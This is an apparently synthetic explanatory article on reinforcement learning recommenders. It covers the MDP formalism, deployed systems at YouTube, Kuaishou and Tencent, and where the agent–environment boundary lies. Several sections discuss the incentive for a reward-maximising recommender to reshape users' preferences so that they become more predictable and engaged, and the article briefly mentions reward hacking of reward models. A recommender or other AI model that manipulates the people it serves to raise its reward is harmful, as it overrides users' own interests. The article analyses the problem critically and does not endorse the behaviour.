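# Agent and environment in reinforcement learning for recommender systems whose users respond

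## Recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem

A recommender chooses which items to show a user, such as the next video in a feed or the books beside a shopping basket. Shops and media platforms use recommenders because their catalogues are too large for anyone to look through. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, records the results and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers have applied it to recommendation since the early 2000s, and large platforms, including Facebook, have deployed versions of it. The mathematics separates an agent, which acts, from an environment, which responds. This suits a program that balances a pole or plays backgammon. But in a recommender the environment includes the user, who acquires new tastes, partly because of what the recommender shows them. A system rewarded for holding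 people's attention can therefore gain by changing the people. How often that happens and what designers should do about it are open questions.

### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

The oldest approach treats recommendation as prediction. In a video feed, for example, a model uses records of past viewing to estimate the probability that a user will click on each video, and the feed shows the videos with the highest estimates. The model may base its estimates on the videos themselves (someone who watched three baking videos gets a fourth) or on what viewers with similar histories liked, which is called collaborative filtering. In both cases, the model predicts what the user would do if left alone, and engineers can test it against old data, but it does not account for how the recommendation affects the user.

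A contextual bandit chooses each recommendation using a "context", which is whatever the system has on record about the user at that moment. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler facing a row of machines finds out only about the one he plays. Similarly, a feed learns how a user reacts to the video it showed and nothing about the others, so it has to recommend some videos of uncertain appeal. The bandit treats each recommendation as a separate decision. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) describes bandits as models of one-step decisions, which reinforcement learning extends to sequences of decisions that serve long-term engagement.

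A bandit assumes that today's choice does not affect the situation the system will face tomorrow. Sometimes that assumption is sound. *Selecting User Histories to Generate LLM Users for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that picks users one at a time based on each user's own features, and a bandit fits the job because no pick affects the next. In a feed that serves the same person every evening, each action can change the situation in which the next one is taken, and full reinforcement learning accounts for this.

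### The parts of the model

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto (2018) define its parts in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. One evening with the video feed can illustrate these parts.

The *agent* is the part of the model that chooses actions, which here is the software that picks the next video. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that receives its actions and returns observations and rewards. It is chiefly the user, but also includes the catalogue, the phone, and the friends who send links. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. An *action* is showing a particular video. If the app displays several at once, the action is the whole list, which the literature calls a slate.

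The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose, such as the last fifty videos, how long the user watched each, and the time of day. Strictly, a state should contain everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement is the Markov assumption, which gives the Markov decision process its name. A viewing record falls well short of it because much of what determines a person's next click happens outside the app. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a study of more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning environments, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that many modern environments violate the assumption.

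A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. In the model, its probability depends on the current state and the action. After a video on bicycle repair, this user might watch to the end with probability 0.7, skip with probability 0.2 and close the app with probability 0.1, and each outcome leaves a different record. The *reward* is a single number the agent receives after each action, such as the minutes watched. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to make the rewards as high as possible.

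"As high as they can be" needs a definition, because rewards arrive over many steps. Write R₁ for the reward from the next video, R₂ for the one after, and so on. The agent's objective is to find the policy π that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + … ], when the agent follows π

The E stands for the average over everything that might happen, since a user's behaviour is uncertain. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, the reward from the tenth video from now counts about 39 per cent as much as the reward from the next one. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". A myopic recommender is therefore one trained only on the immediate reward of each recommendation. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count at all.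 A designer can end the sum at a fixed point, such as the last video of the session, or let it continue indefinitely and rely on discounting to shrink the distant terms. In the second case, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 the total is 10, the same as for ten undiscounted steps.

### Why anyone wanted a longer horizon

The reason to treat recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem is that a recommendation can affect later visits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed can show a comedy clip, which the user will watch for 3 minutes, or the first episode of a serial, which the user will watch for 2. After the clip, the next visit lasts 3 minutes, as it would have anyway. After the episode, it lasts 5, because the user wants to know what happens. A myopic system, which counts only the current visit, shows the clip. If the next visit also counts, with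 a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the clip is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 minutes and the episode is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The episode has the higher value whenever γ is above 0.5.

Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005) argued early, in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, that recommendation is a sequence of decisions and that a system predicting only the next purchase is solving the wrong problem. For example, a site selling electronics might suggest a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance of a sale, or a video camera, with a 0.5 chance. The camera can be the better suggestion even if its sale earns less, because camera owners come back for accessories.

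They built such a system for Mitos, an Israeli online bookstore with about 15,000 titles. The state was the customer's last few purchases, usually three. The action was the book to recommend, or in practice a list of three, and the reward was the shop's net profit on whatever the customer bought. A customer could take a recommendation, choose another book or buy nothing. The system could not learn from scratch, because its first recommendations would have been random and no shop would accept that. The team therefore first estimated the probability of each response from sales records that predated any recommendations. They assumed that recommending a book raises its chance of sale in proportion to its earlier chance, and that leaving it off the list lowers that chance. The shop updated these estimates every two or three weeks from what customers did.

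One consequence of the design matters for everything that came later. In the system's calculation, the extra value of recommending book *r* to a customer in state *s* is

Δ(s, r) = [ P(buys r if recommended) − P(buys r if not) ] × V(state after buying r)

where V is the discounted profit that the shop can expect from that point on. A bestseller that the customer would have bought anyway scores close to zero. High scores go to books whose sale depends on the recommendation and leads on to further sales. As early as 2005, then, a commercial recommender was ranking items by its own effect on the customer's behaviour. It did so without any representation of the customer's tastes: the model contained purchases and profits, and nothing else about the person.

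The 2005 results give only limited evidence that planning ahead increased profit. The shop randomly assigned customers either to the MDP system or to a version that only predicted purchases, and average profit per user was 28 per cent higher in the MDP group. But when the team randomly reshuffled the data, 8 per cent of the reshufflings produced a gap at least as large, so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. In simulations based on the learned model, the best long-term policy earned 118.5 shekels a session, 1.3 per cent more than the 117.0 earned by recommending the most likely purchases. Shani and colleagues conceded that the predictive model alone could do very well. They also had the shop switch recommendations off for a week, and profit per session fell by 17 per cent. However, that test compared two successive weeks, and it is evidence for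 the value of having recommendations at all more than for the value of planning them.

Interest revived when deep neural networks made much larger problems tractable. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, say the main attraction is that reinforcement learning accounts for the interaction between user and system, which methods trained on fixed data usually ignore. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that the newer systems achieved significantly higher engagement in news and social media than both static prediction and bandits. They add that the state has to include the user's behaviour, because without it the agent could not anticipate future rewards and might lose its advantage over simpler methods. Including that behaviour therefore makes reinforcement learning worth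 using, but it also lets a policy depend on how users react over time.

### Two sources of changing preferences

People's preferences change whether or not a recommender is involved. A user has a child, moves to another country, or gets caught up in a World Cup, and wants different videos afterwards. Watching videos also changes preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) separate "natural" shifts, which would have happened without the recommender, from induced shifts, which are the difference between what a person came to want and what the same person would have come to want otherwise. They hold that every recommender, even a myopic one, induces some shifts, so a designer who picks a policy is also picking its effects on users.

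Only one of the two sources of preference change depends on the agent's actions. If the World Cup raises a user's appetite for football equally whatever the feed shows, the agent can only adapt to the change. An induced shift occurs under some policies and not others, and where it leads to more minutes watched, the objective favours the policies that produce it.

It is hard to tell from purchase records whether a recommender changed a customer's preferences, something else changed them, or they stayed the same. Shani and colleagues noticed that customers who bought Roger Zelazny's fantasy novels, which draw heavily on myth, often went on to buy books about Greek or Hindu mythology, while buyers of mythology did not go on to buy Zelazny. The same sequence of purchases could arise in three ways. The shop may have induced an interest in myth by recommending the first novel, the customer may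 have developed that interest after finding the novel on a friend's shelf, or the customer may have liked myths all along.

### The user as dynamics and as the person served

Luo and colleagues propose splitting an MDP into an environment and a task. The environment consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities, which they describe as the "immutable laws of the world". The task consists of the reward, the discount factor and the horizon. The split is natural for a robot arm, where friction and gravity belong to the environment and lifting a cup is the task. A user of a video feed belongs to both parts, because the transition probabilities describe how the user reacts and the recommender's purpose is, at least nominally, to benefit the user.

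An agent that maximises reward exploits whatever regularities the transitions contain. This is uncontroversial when a robot exploits friction, but if watching one kind of video makes a person keener on more of the same, that is also a regularity, and the mathematics does not distinguish between the two. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement measures put no value, positive or negative, on a change of preferences, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well provided the user stayed engaged. Sutton and Barto illustrate the general problem with a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may find ways to capture them and still lose. The failure, if it is one, is much harder to see in a recommender than in a lost chess game, because a user whose tastes have changed may be quite content by the standard of the new tastes.

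Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the concern for general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Designers typically build content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell argued that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find out what people like and offer it to them, because it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he blamed the algorithms' effect on users for the resurgence of fascism, among other things.

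This claim about existing platforms is an inference rather than a finding, drawn from how a reward-maximising system behaves and an empirical premise about political extremes. It also assumes a reward that covers more than the next click, because a system rewarded only for the current recommendation gains nothing from making a user more predictable next month. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage at length and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubts that existing ones do. It argues that changing people is difficult, and that any gain from doing so would be too small to detect next to the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes introducing someone to a new channel, which gives them information, from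 changing what they want.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, later stated the point more cautiously, writing that a machine may gradually mould a person's preferences in directions that make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does. In the same year, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that the degree to which undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured".

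## How deployed recommenders define state, action and reward

Russell's argument applies only to recommenders whose reward covers more than the next click. The formal model does not specify how much the reward covers, what the system records about a user, or what counts as an action, so engineers decide. Engineers at YouTube and at two Chinese companies, Kuaishou and Tencent, have published detailed accounts of their choices. These accounts often refer to two units of time, the request and the session. A request is one call from the app for more items, as when a user scrolls to the end of a page. A session is one continuous visit, which may contain many requests. A system can use the vocabulary and algorithms of reinforcement learning with a reward that covers only the present request.

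### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in games, where a program can play millions of practice rounds. Rawat (2026) calls this "simulator omnipotence" in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. A video platform has no realistic simulator of its users, so it has to learn mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders showed them. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google learned from such logs at YouTube.

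The system's state is a list of numbers summarising the user. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, updates the state after each video, also using the page, the device and the time. The action is to pick a candidate video from a catalogue of millions, and a separate model ranks the candidates before the user sees any of them. The reward reflects various user activities, and a video that the user doesn't click earns zero. Each recommendation is credited with the rewards of the next 4 to 10 hours, which can include a second visit on the same evening but nothing from the following week.

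REINFORCE, the learning algorithm, raises the probability of a recommendation in proportion to the total reward that followed it. This works when the policy in training also produced the data, but YouTube's logs came from older systems, so a video that those systems showed often would be credited often, regardless of its quality. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that favours the worst, picking the 1-point item 10 times in 55 and the 10-point item once in 55. Uncorrected training ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its frequency in the logs, so it chooses the best item less than 5 per cent of the time, as rarely as the worst.

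Off-policy correction removes this bias by weighting each logged example:

weight = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the new policy would pick video *a* in state *s*, and β is the probability that the old systems would have picked it. If the new policy would show a video twice as often as the old systems did, each logged showing of that video counts double. With this weighting, training in the ten-item example settles on the best item however skewed the logs are. YouTube could not record β directly because many systems had contributed to the logs, so it trained a second output of the same network to estimate it. It also capped the weight at about 20, because without a cap a video that the old systems almost never showed could dominate training after one chance click. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52 per cent.

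The exact correction also multiplies by the same ratio for every later recommendation and adjusts for how often the two policies bring users into each state. Chen and colleagues dropped these terms because their products vary too much. As a result, training credits each recommendation with the reward that followed under the old recommenders. It can therefore undervalue a sequence of videos that raises reward only when completed, if the old recommenders rarely completed it. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a successor that restores the ratios for several steps and optimises the discounted reward of a whole session.

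The top-K adjustment deals with a different mismatch: the policy learns to pick one video, but the page shows several. Chen and colleagues assume that a user interacts with at most one item on the page, and that an item's reward does not depend on its neighbours. If the system fills the page by drawing K times from its probabilities, a video with probability π appears somewhere on it with probability

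α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

Training on α instead of π multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1). With K = 16, the value YouTube used, updates for a video at π = 0.01 are almost 14 times as large as they would be under π. At π = 0.3, the video already appears on more than 99 per cent of pages, and its updates are only about 8 per cent as large. Training therefore raises a good video's probability quickly until the video is nearly certain to appear, then slows, leaving the remaining probability for other videos.

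In live tests, off-policy correction did not significantly change viewing time, though users watched 0.53 per cent more videos. The top-K adjustment then increased viewing time by 0.85 per cent. Both arms of every test used the same reward function, so these figures measure the benefit of better learning from logs, not what YouTube gained by counting 4 to 10 hours instead of one click.

### SlateQ and the value of a list

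Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of the longer horizon. Their system, SlateQ, also ran on YouTube, but unlike the REINFORCE system, it estimates how much engagement will follow from each choice. Its state is the user's history and fixed attributes, and its action is the whole slate. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten videos from a thousand, so no platform could try every slate.

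SlateQ estimates values for single videos and works out the slate's value from those. This needs two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from each slate, and picking nothing counts as choosing a "null item". Both the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked, whatever else was on offer. Write Q̄(s, i) for the long-term value of item *i* once the user has chosen it, which is the immediate engagement plus the discounted value of everything after. Then the value of slate A is

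Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i), summed over the items in A

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks *i*. The platform's existing click predictions supply this.

In the earlier example, with γ = 0.9, a comedy clip was worth 5.7 minutes and the first episode of a serial 6.5. A user who picks nothing watches nothing now and the usual 3 minutes on the next visit, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 minutes. If a user who sees both picks the clip with probability 0.5, the episode with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.2, the slate is worth 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.3 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 5.34 minutes.

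The item values come from pairs of consecutive visits. After a user watches video *i*, the system observes the engagement *r*, the user's new state s′ and the next slate A′. It then moves its estimate of Q̄(s, i) towards

r + γ Σ P(j | s′, A′) × Q̄(s′, j), summed over the items in A′

which is the engagement just seen plus the estimated worth of the next slate. Repeated over many visits, this passes value backwards, so that a video that tends to precede long visits earns a high score. To build a slate, the live system sorts videos by their immediate appeal multiplied by their long-term value.

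The second assumption limits what SlateQ can learn about responsive users, meaning users whose preferences, beliefs or habits change in response to what the system shows. Ie and colleagues concede that a thumbnail the user sees but does not click may still arouse curiosity later. Chen and colleagues similarly left unclicked videos out of the state. Both systems can detect a change that follows from watching a video, but they cannot trace a change to thumbnails the user scrolled past.

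The live test ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's homepage traffic. Rewards counted for a fixed number of days, with a discount that depended on the time between visits, so they extended past the session. The control was the production ranker, which used the same network structure and inputs but scored videos by immediate expected engagement. Users in the SlateQ group spent significantly more time engaged. This is much better evidence for the value of a longer horizon than the REINFORCE results, because the two rankers differed mainly in how far ahead they counted rewards.

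The test does not show how SlateQ increased the time users spent. In Ie and colleagues' simulations, the long-horizon versions recommended better documents than the myopic version because simulated users stayed longer after seeing good ones. Real users may also stay longer for worse reasons, and total engagement would not show the difference.

### Rewarding the user's return

Kuaishou, whose short-video apps have about 400 million daily users, has gone further by rewarding the user's return to the app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) treats each request as one step in a process with no fixed end, and aims to minimise the total time between sessions. If a user closes the app at ten in the evening and opens it at seven the next morning, the gap is nine hours. A policy that brings the user back at six does better.

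Cai uses reinforcement learning because nobody can attribute a user's return to the app to a single video or even a single list, so models that score items or lists separately cannot optimise it. The signal is also slow and noisy, since people open an app for many reasons unrelated to yesterday's videos. Cai reports significant improvements in retention and in the number of daily users, and Kuaishou launched the system in full. The system optimises a habit, how soon people open the app again, and its reward covers a longer period than that of any other system described here.

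### Generative recommenders

Since then, Kuaishou has built recommenders that resemble language models. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec team, 2025) describes one that served a quarter of the traffic at the time of the experiments. It represents every video as a sequence of three codes, called semantic IDs, that capture what the video is about. The state is the user's profile and viewing history, about 3,000 tokens long in the live version. The action is to generate three codes, one after another, much as a chatbot generates words, and the codes identify a video. The model first learns to predict logged recommendations and is then trained with reinforcement learning.

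In the first version of OneRec, the reward in that phase came from a reward model, a separate network that predicts users' reactions and combines them into one score. The OneRec team give two reasons for moving away from it. The first is that generating and scoring extra recommendations took so much computation that they could do it for only 1 per cent of users. The second is the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit quirks of the reward model without any real improvement, though they do not document a case.

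The second version bases its reward on what users do. Raw viewing time would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. Suppose a user has seen 20 one-minute videos and watched 40 seconds or less of 18 of them. Watching 40 seconds of a new one then scores 18/20, or 0.9. In each training batch, the top quarter of scores get +1, any video the user explicitly disliked gets −1, and everything else gets 0. Because each score is relative to the user's own history, a general rise in viewing time would increase the reward only until the history reflected it.

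The computer produces the three codes in three steps, but the user sees one video, and the reward calculation includes only the user's response to that video, not to any later one. In the terms of the formal model, this is a contextual bandit trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The OneRec team acknowledge this. They chose viewing time because it correlates with time in the app and with seven-day retention, and they list direct optimisation of long-term value as future work.

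The choice of reward still had a large effect on how much users commented. The team trained the same model with each kind of reward and compared both with the first version of OneRec. On the main Kuaishou app, the reward model raised comments by 15.5 per cent and time in the app by 0.27 per cent, while live feedback raised them by 0.9 and 0.30 per cent. In a one-week test on 5 per cent of traffic, the full system, which used live feedback alone, increased time in the app by 0.47 per cent on the main app and 0.74 per cent on a lighter version. Those gains include the effect of a new network design. When the team sent all of a test group's traffic through the new system, views of "cold-start" videos, which have little viewing history, fell by 45 per cent on the main app and 37 per cent on the lighter one.

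Related systems change where the reward comes from more than how far it reaches. *OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to Kuaishou's shops, where purchases are too rare to learn from quickly. Its reward comes from the existing ranking model, which predicts clicks and purchases for each item. Sales rose by 14.7 per cent for product listings, 10.3 per cent for short videos and 4.9 per cent for live streams. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends advertisements inside live sales broadcasts, where the products and the seller's pitch can change within minutes. The state separates visits to live rooms from likes, cart clicks and orders, and the action is a code that the system refreshes as the broadcast changes. From time to time the current policy generates a group of candidate ads, and training shifts the policy towards those with better engagement and commercial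 value. Revenue rose by 16.1 per cent over the previous system. As with OneRec-V2, both results compare whole systems, so they do not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

*TGR* (TGR team, 2026) describes a Tencent model that generates a whole slate at once. The model learns from pairs of slates, one better than the other in ranking, user interest and diversity, and it raised average watch time by up to 1.22 per cent in live tests. SlateQ split the slate into items to make a longer horizon tractable, whereas Tencent's model keeps the slate whole but its training compares single displays. The paper also surveys eight other industrial systems and lists reinforcement learning for only four.

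Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, do without retraining altogether. Their system, also at Kuaishou, applies a reward while it generates each code:

Q(j) ∝ P(j) × exp(R(j) / b)

P(j) is the original model's probability for code *j*, R(j) is the code's estimated business value, and *b* controls how close the new probabilities stay to the original ones. With b = 1, two codes with original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 0 and 1 get new probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.64. Engineers use a formula of the same form to train chatbots on human feedback. Yang and colleagues call this adjustment "policy improvement", a standard term in reinforcement learning, but it takes place entirely within one recommendation.

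### When the action is to make the video

All these systems choose among existing items. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead generates video advertisements on Kuaishou. One model predicts codes for content and style from the user's history. A second turns the codes into a shot-by-shot script, adding product details. Three software agents then plan the pictures, sound and effects, and other tools render the video. For example, the system produces an advertisement tailored to a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care and bargains.

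The reward for a generated video is

R = R_feedback − λ₁ max(0, τ₁ − R_align) − λ₂ max(0, τ₂ − R_quality)

The first term adds observed clicks, likes and purchases to the predictions of existing ranking models, because real responses are rare and arrive late. The other terms penalize a video that falls below a threshold τ for matching the user's interests or for technical quality, and the weights λ change during training. The match is between the video and the codes that the system predicted for the user, so it tests whether the video fits the system's estimate of that person's interests, which may be wrong. The reward is calculated separately for each video and does not count later visits.

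Generating a video takes far too long to do while a user waits, so the system keeps a stock of generated videos, serves the closest match and queues the missing ones for production. When a request arrives, the action is still a choice from a catalogue, but the system keeps adding videos to match the interests it predicts. In live tests, the full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87 per cent over a generative recommender that only retrieves existing videos. Better codes accounted for 0.90 points of this, which leaves about one point for the generated videos.

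### How far the rewards reach

| System | Action | Reward | Last event that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Nominate videos | Clicks and other activity | 4 to 10 hours later |
| Ie and colleagues | Rank a slate | Engagement | A fixed number of days later |
| Cai | Answer each request | Shorter gaps between sessions | No fixed limit |
| OneRec team | Generate a video's codes | Relative viewing time, dislikes | Response to that video |
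| Zhang and colleagues | Generate an item's codes | Predicted clicks and purchases | Response to that item |
| Ye and colleagues | Generate an ad's codes | Engagement and commercial value | Response to that ad |
| TGR team | Generate a slate | Preference between slates | Response to that slate |
| Cheng and colleagues | Generate a video | Clicks, likes, purchases | Response to that video |

The generative systems are newer and larger than the others, and their rewards cover a shorter period. The argument that a recommender will give up engagement today to change a user in ways that increase engagement next month applies directly to Cai's system, to SlateQ only over the days its rewards count, and hardly at all to OneRec-V2. It would apply to OneRec-V2's successors if the team carries out its plan to optimise long-term value.

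Companies also choose systems by their results over longer periods than the systems plan for. The OneRec team judged its model on a week of live traffic, with seven-day retention as one of two main measures, and the TGR team approves models based on results for whole lists and sessions. A recommender that counts only the current video may therefore have been deployed because people stayed longer, or came back more often, during its trial week.

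## Where the line between agent and environment is drawn

The agent in OneRec-V2 has a horizon of one video if it is the model alone, but at least a week if it also includes the engineers who judged the model on a week of traffic. An MDP can describe either, so nobody can say whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users without first specifying what the recommender includes.

### The limit of control

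In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. They place the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, "not of its knowledge". An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard task, just as someone can understand a Rubik's cube perfectly and fail to solve it. The boundary is usually inside the physical surface of a machine or body, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles. The reward calculation is also outside the agent, even when it runs on the same computer, because it defines the task.

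Anything an agent does not fully control belongs to its environment. A feed chooses which video to show but does not fully control whether anyone watches, so the user is part of the environment, however well the feed predicts that user's behaviour. The boundary stays the same even if the feed can raise the chance of a click from 10 to 90 per cent. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. On that view, a click that the feed could reliably produce on demand would be closer to an action than to an observation.

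Sutton and Barto accept that the line between agent and environment can go in different places for different purposes. A driver's actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, the torque on the tyres, the twitches of muscles, or the choice of where to go. In an exercise they leave unanswered, they ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. In practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards fixes the boundary. One machine can also contain several agents. YouTube's REINFORCE system nominates videos and a separate model ranks them, so the ranker is part of the nominating policy's environment.

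The question is still open. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the field for having a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent.

### What changes when the line moves

A program that plays Atari games usually shrinks the screen image before passing it to a neural network. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this step can count as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the state is the small image if the shrinking belongs to the environment and the full screen if it belongs to the agent. The optimal value function, which gives the highest expected reward obtainable from each state and action, generally differs between the two descriptions. A claim that an algorithm learns the optimal values is therefore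 incomplete unless it specifies which description it uses.

Jiang's smallest example has two contexts and one action. Set in a feed, it might look like this. The feed has only one video. Half the time the user is alone and watches it, for a reward of 1, and half the time the user has company and skips it, for a reward of 0. The phone's raw data distinguish the two situations, but a pre-processing step discards the difference, and the learner has just one candidate prediction, a reward of 0.5 in every case. A standard guarantee for a learner of this kind is

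value of the learned policy ≥ v* − 2√( C × (ε + ε_approx) )

Here v* is the value of the best policy, which is 0.5. C reflects how well the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data, which the example sets to 0. ε_approx is the average squared gap between the true expected reward in each context and the best prediction the learner can make.

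If the pre-processing step belongs to the environment, the agent faces a single context with an expected reward of 0.5. The prediction is exact, so ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. If the step belongs to the agent, it faces two contexts, with expected rewards of 1 and 0. The prediction misses each by 0.5, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is worthless because rewards are never negative. Yet the data, the calculation and the video are the same in both cases, and with only one action available, the feed's expected reward cannot be lower than 0.5.

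The boundary between agent and environment affects the optimal values and the best policy, but not the algorithm's behaviour or the expected reward of a fixed policy. The algorithm's behaviour stays the same because it uses the context only through the number its predictor assigns to each logged example, and that number is the same wherever the boundary is. The expected reward of a fixed policy stays the same because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results.

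For recommenders, the placement of the line matters most because the best policy depends on it. Suppose a user wants comedy on a given evening with probability *p*, which is at least 0.5, and otherwise wants news, and watches only what they want. Earlier recommendations can raise *p*. A feed that cannot observe the user's mood will show comedy and succeed with probability *p*, so it gains from raising *p*. If it could observe the mood, it would always succeed and would gain nothing from raising *p*. Jiang constructs an abstract problem with this structure, without users, to show that the choices of an agent that observes everything can be useless as examples for an agent that observes less. In the feed, the incentive Russell described, to make people more predictable, exists only if the system has to guess. Every real feed has to guess, so an analysis that includes the user's mood in the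 state the agent observes would miss the incentive.

Jiang does not propose abandoning analyses that depend on the boundary, which are mathematically easier. Changes to the software around an agent can still affect its performance. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) examines an option in Atari software that ends an episode when the player loses a life. Two common packages turn it on by default and two leave it off, and the setting can have a large effect on how well agents perform. The option changes what the agent experiences in training, whereas Jiang's two descriptions do not. The equivalent choice in a feed is whether an episode ends when the user closes the app. If it does, recommendations receive no credit in training for the user's visit the next day.

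### Agency relative to a frame

Jiang assumes there is an agent and asks where its boundary lies. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, which they collectively call a reference frame. They start from four conditions adapted from earlier work in philosophy and biology: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.

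Each condition for agency depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as an object, depending on what the person is doing with it. To conclude that a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its own collapse, one must choose which causes to consider. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees, and any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero. A policy that maps states to actions responds to what it observes, but it responds the same way each time a state recurs, so one observer may call it adaptive and another may call it fixed. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) supports this last point by proving that any agent can be redescribed, in infinitely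 many ways, as switching among a set of other policies.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, and they say that a formal proof is still to come. They make a good case that judging whether a system is an agent requires a frame. Their further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is harder to accept without qualification, because a possible frame can still be a poor one for the question at hand. They mention one candidate principle for choosing a frame, Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us explain or predict it, but they leave the matter open.

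### A test for adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, which an experimenter could in principle test. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will go left. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

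The thermostat alone fails the test because it would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. In reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues likewise hold that a trained policy whose parameters no longer change is generally not an agent, but that the training process that produced it is.

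To apply the test to changes in users, we have to vary how people react to recommendations. Imagine two towns whose residents start with the same tastes. In the first, a week of bicycle-repair videos leaves people wanting more of them, and in the second it leaves them tired of the subject. By the end of the week, any competent feed will show the towns different videos, because it tracks tastes and those now differ. A sign of more than tracking would be that the feed follows a different rule in each town for users in the same state. In the first town, for example, it would show bicycle repair to people who do not yet care for it, giving up some viewing time today because of what they will want next week.

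Kenton and colleagues also give a test for telling ends from means. If the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse was, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Similarly, suppose new tastes had no effect on later viewing. If the feed then stopped treating the towns differently, the new tastes were a means to viewing time. In this limited sense, one can say that a system pursues a change in its users, whether or not it has awareness or intention.

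### One feed, four boundaries

The answer for a particular feed depends on how much of the operation the boundary takes in.

| Inside the boundary | Action | Feedback | Different rules in the two towns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking policy | Show a video | The user's response, which enters the viewing record | No, once training has stopped |
| Policy and training loop | Show videos and revise the ranking rule | Rewards over the period that training counts | Yes, if that period includes later viewing |
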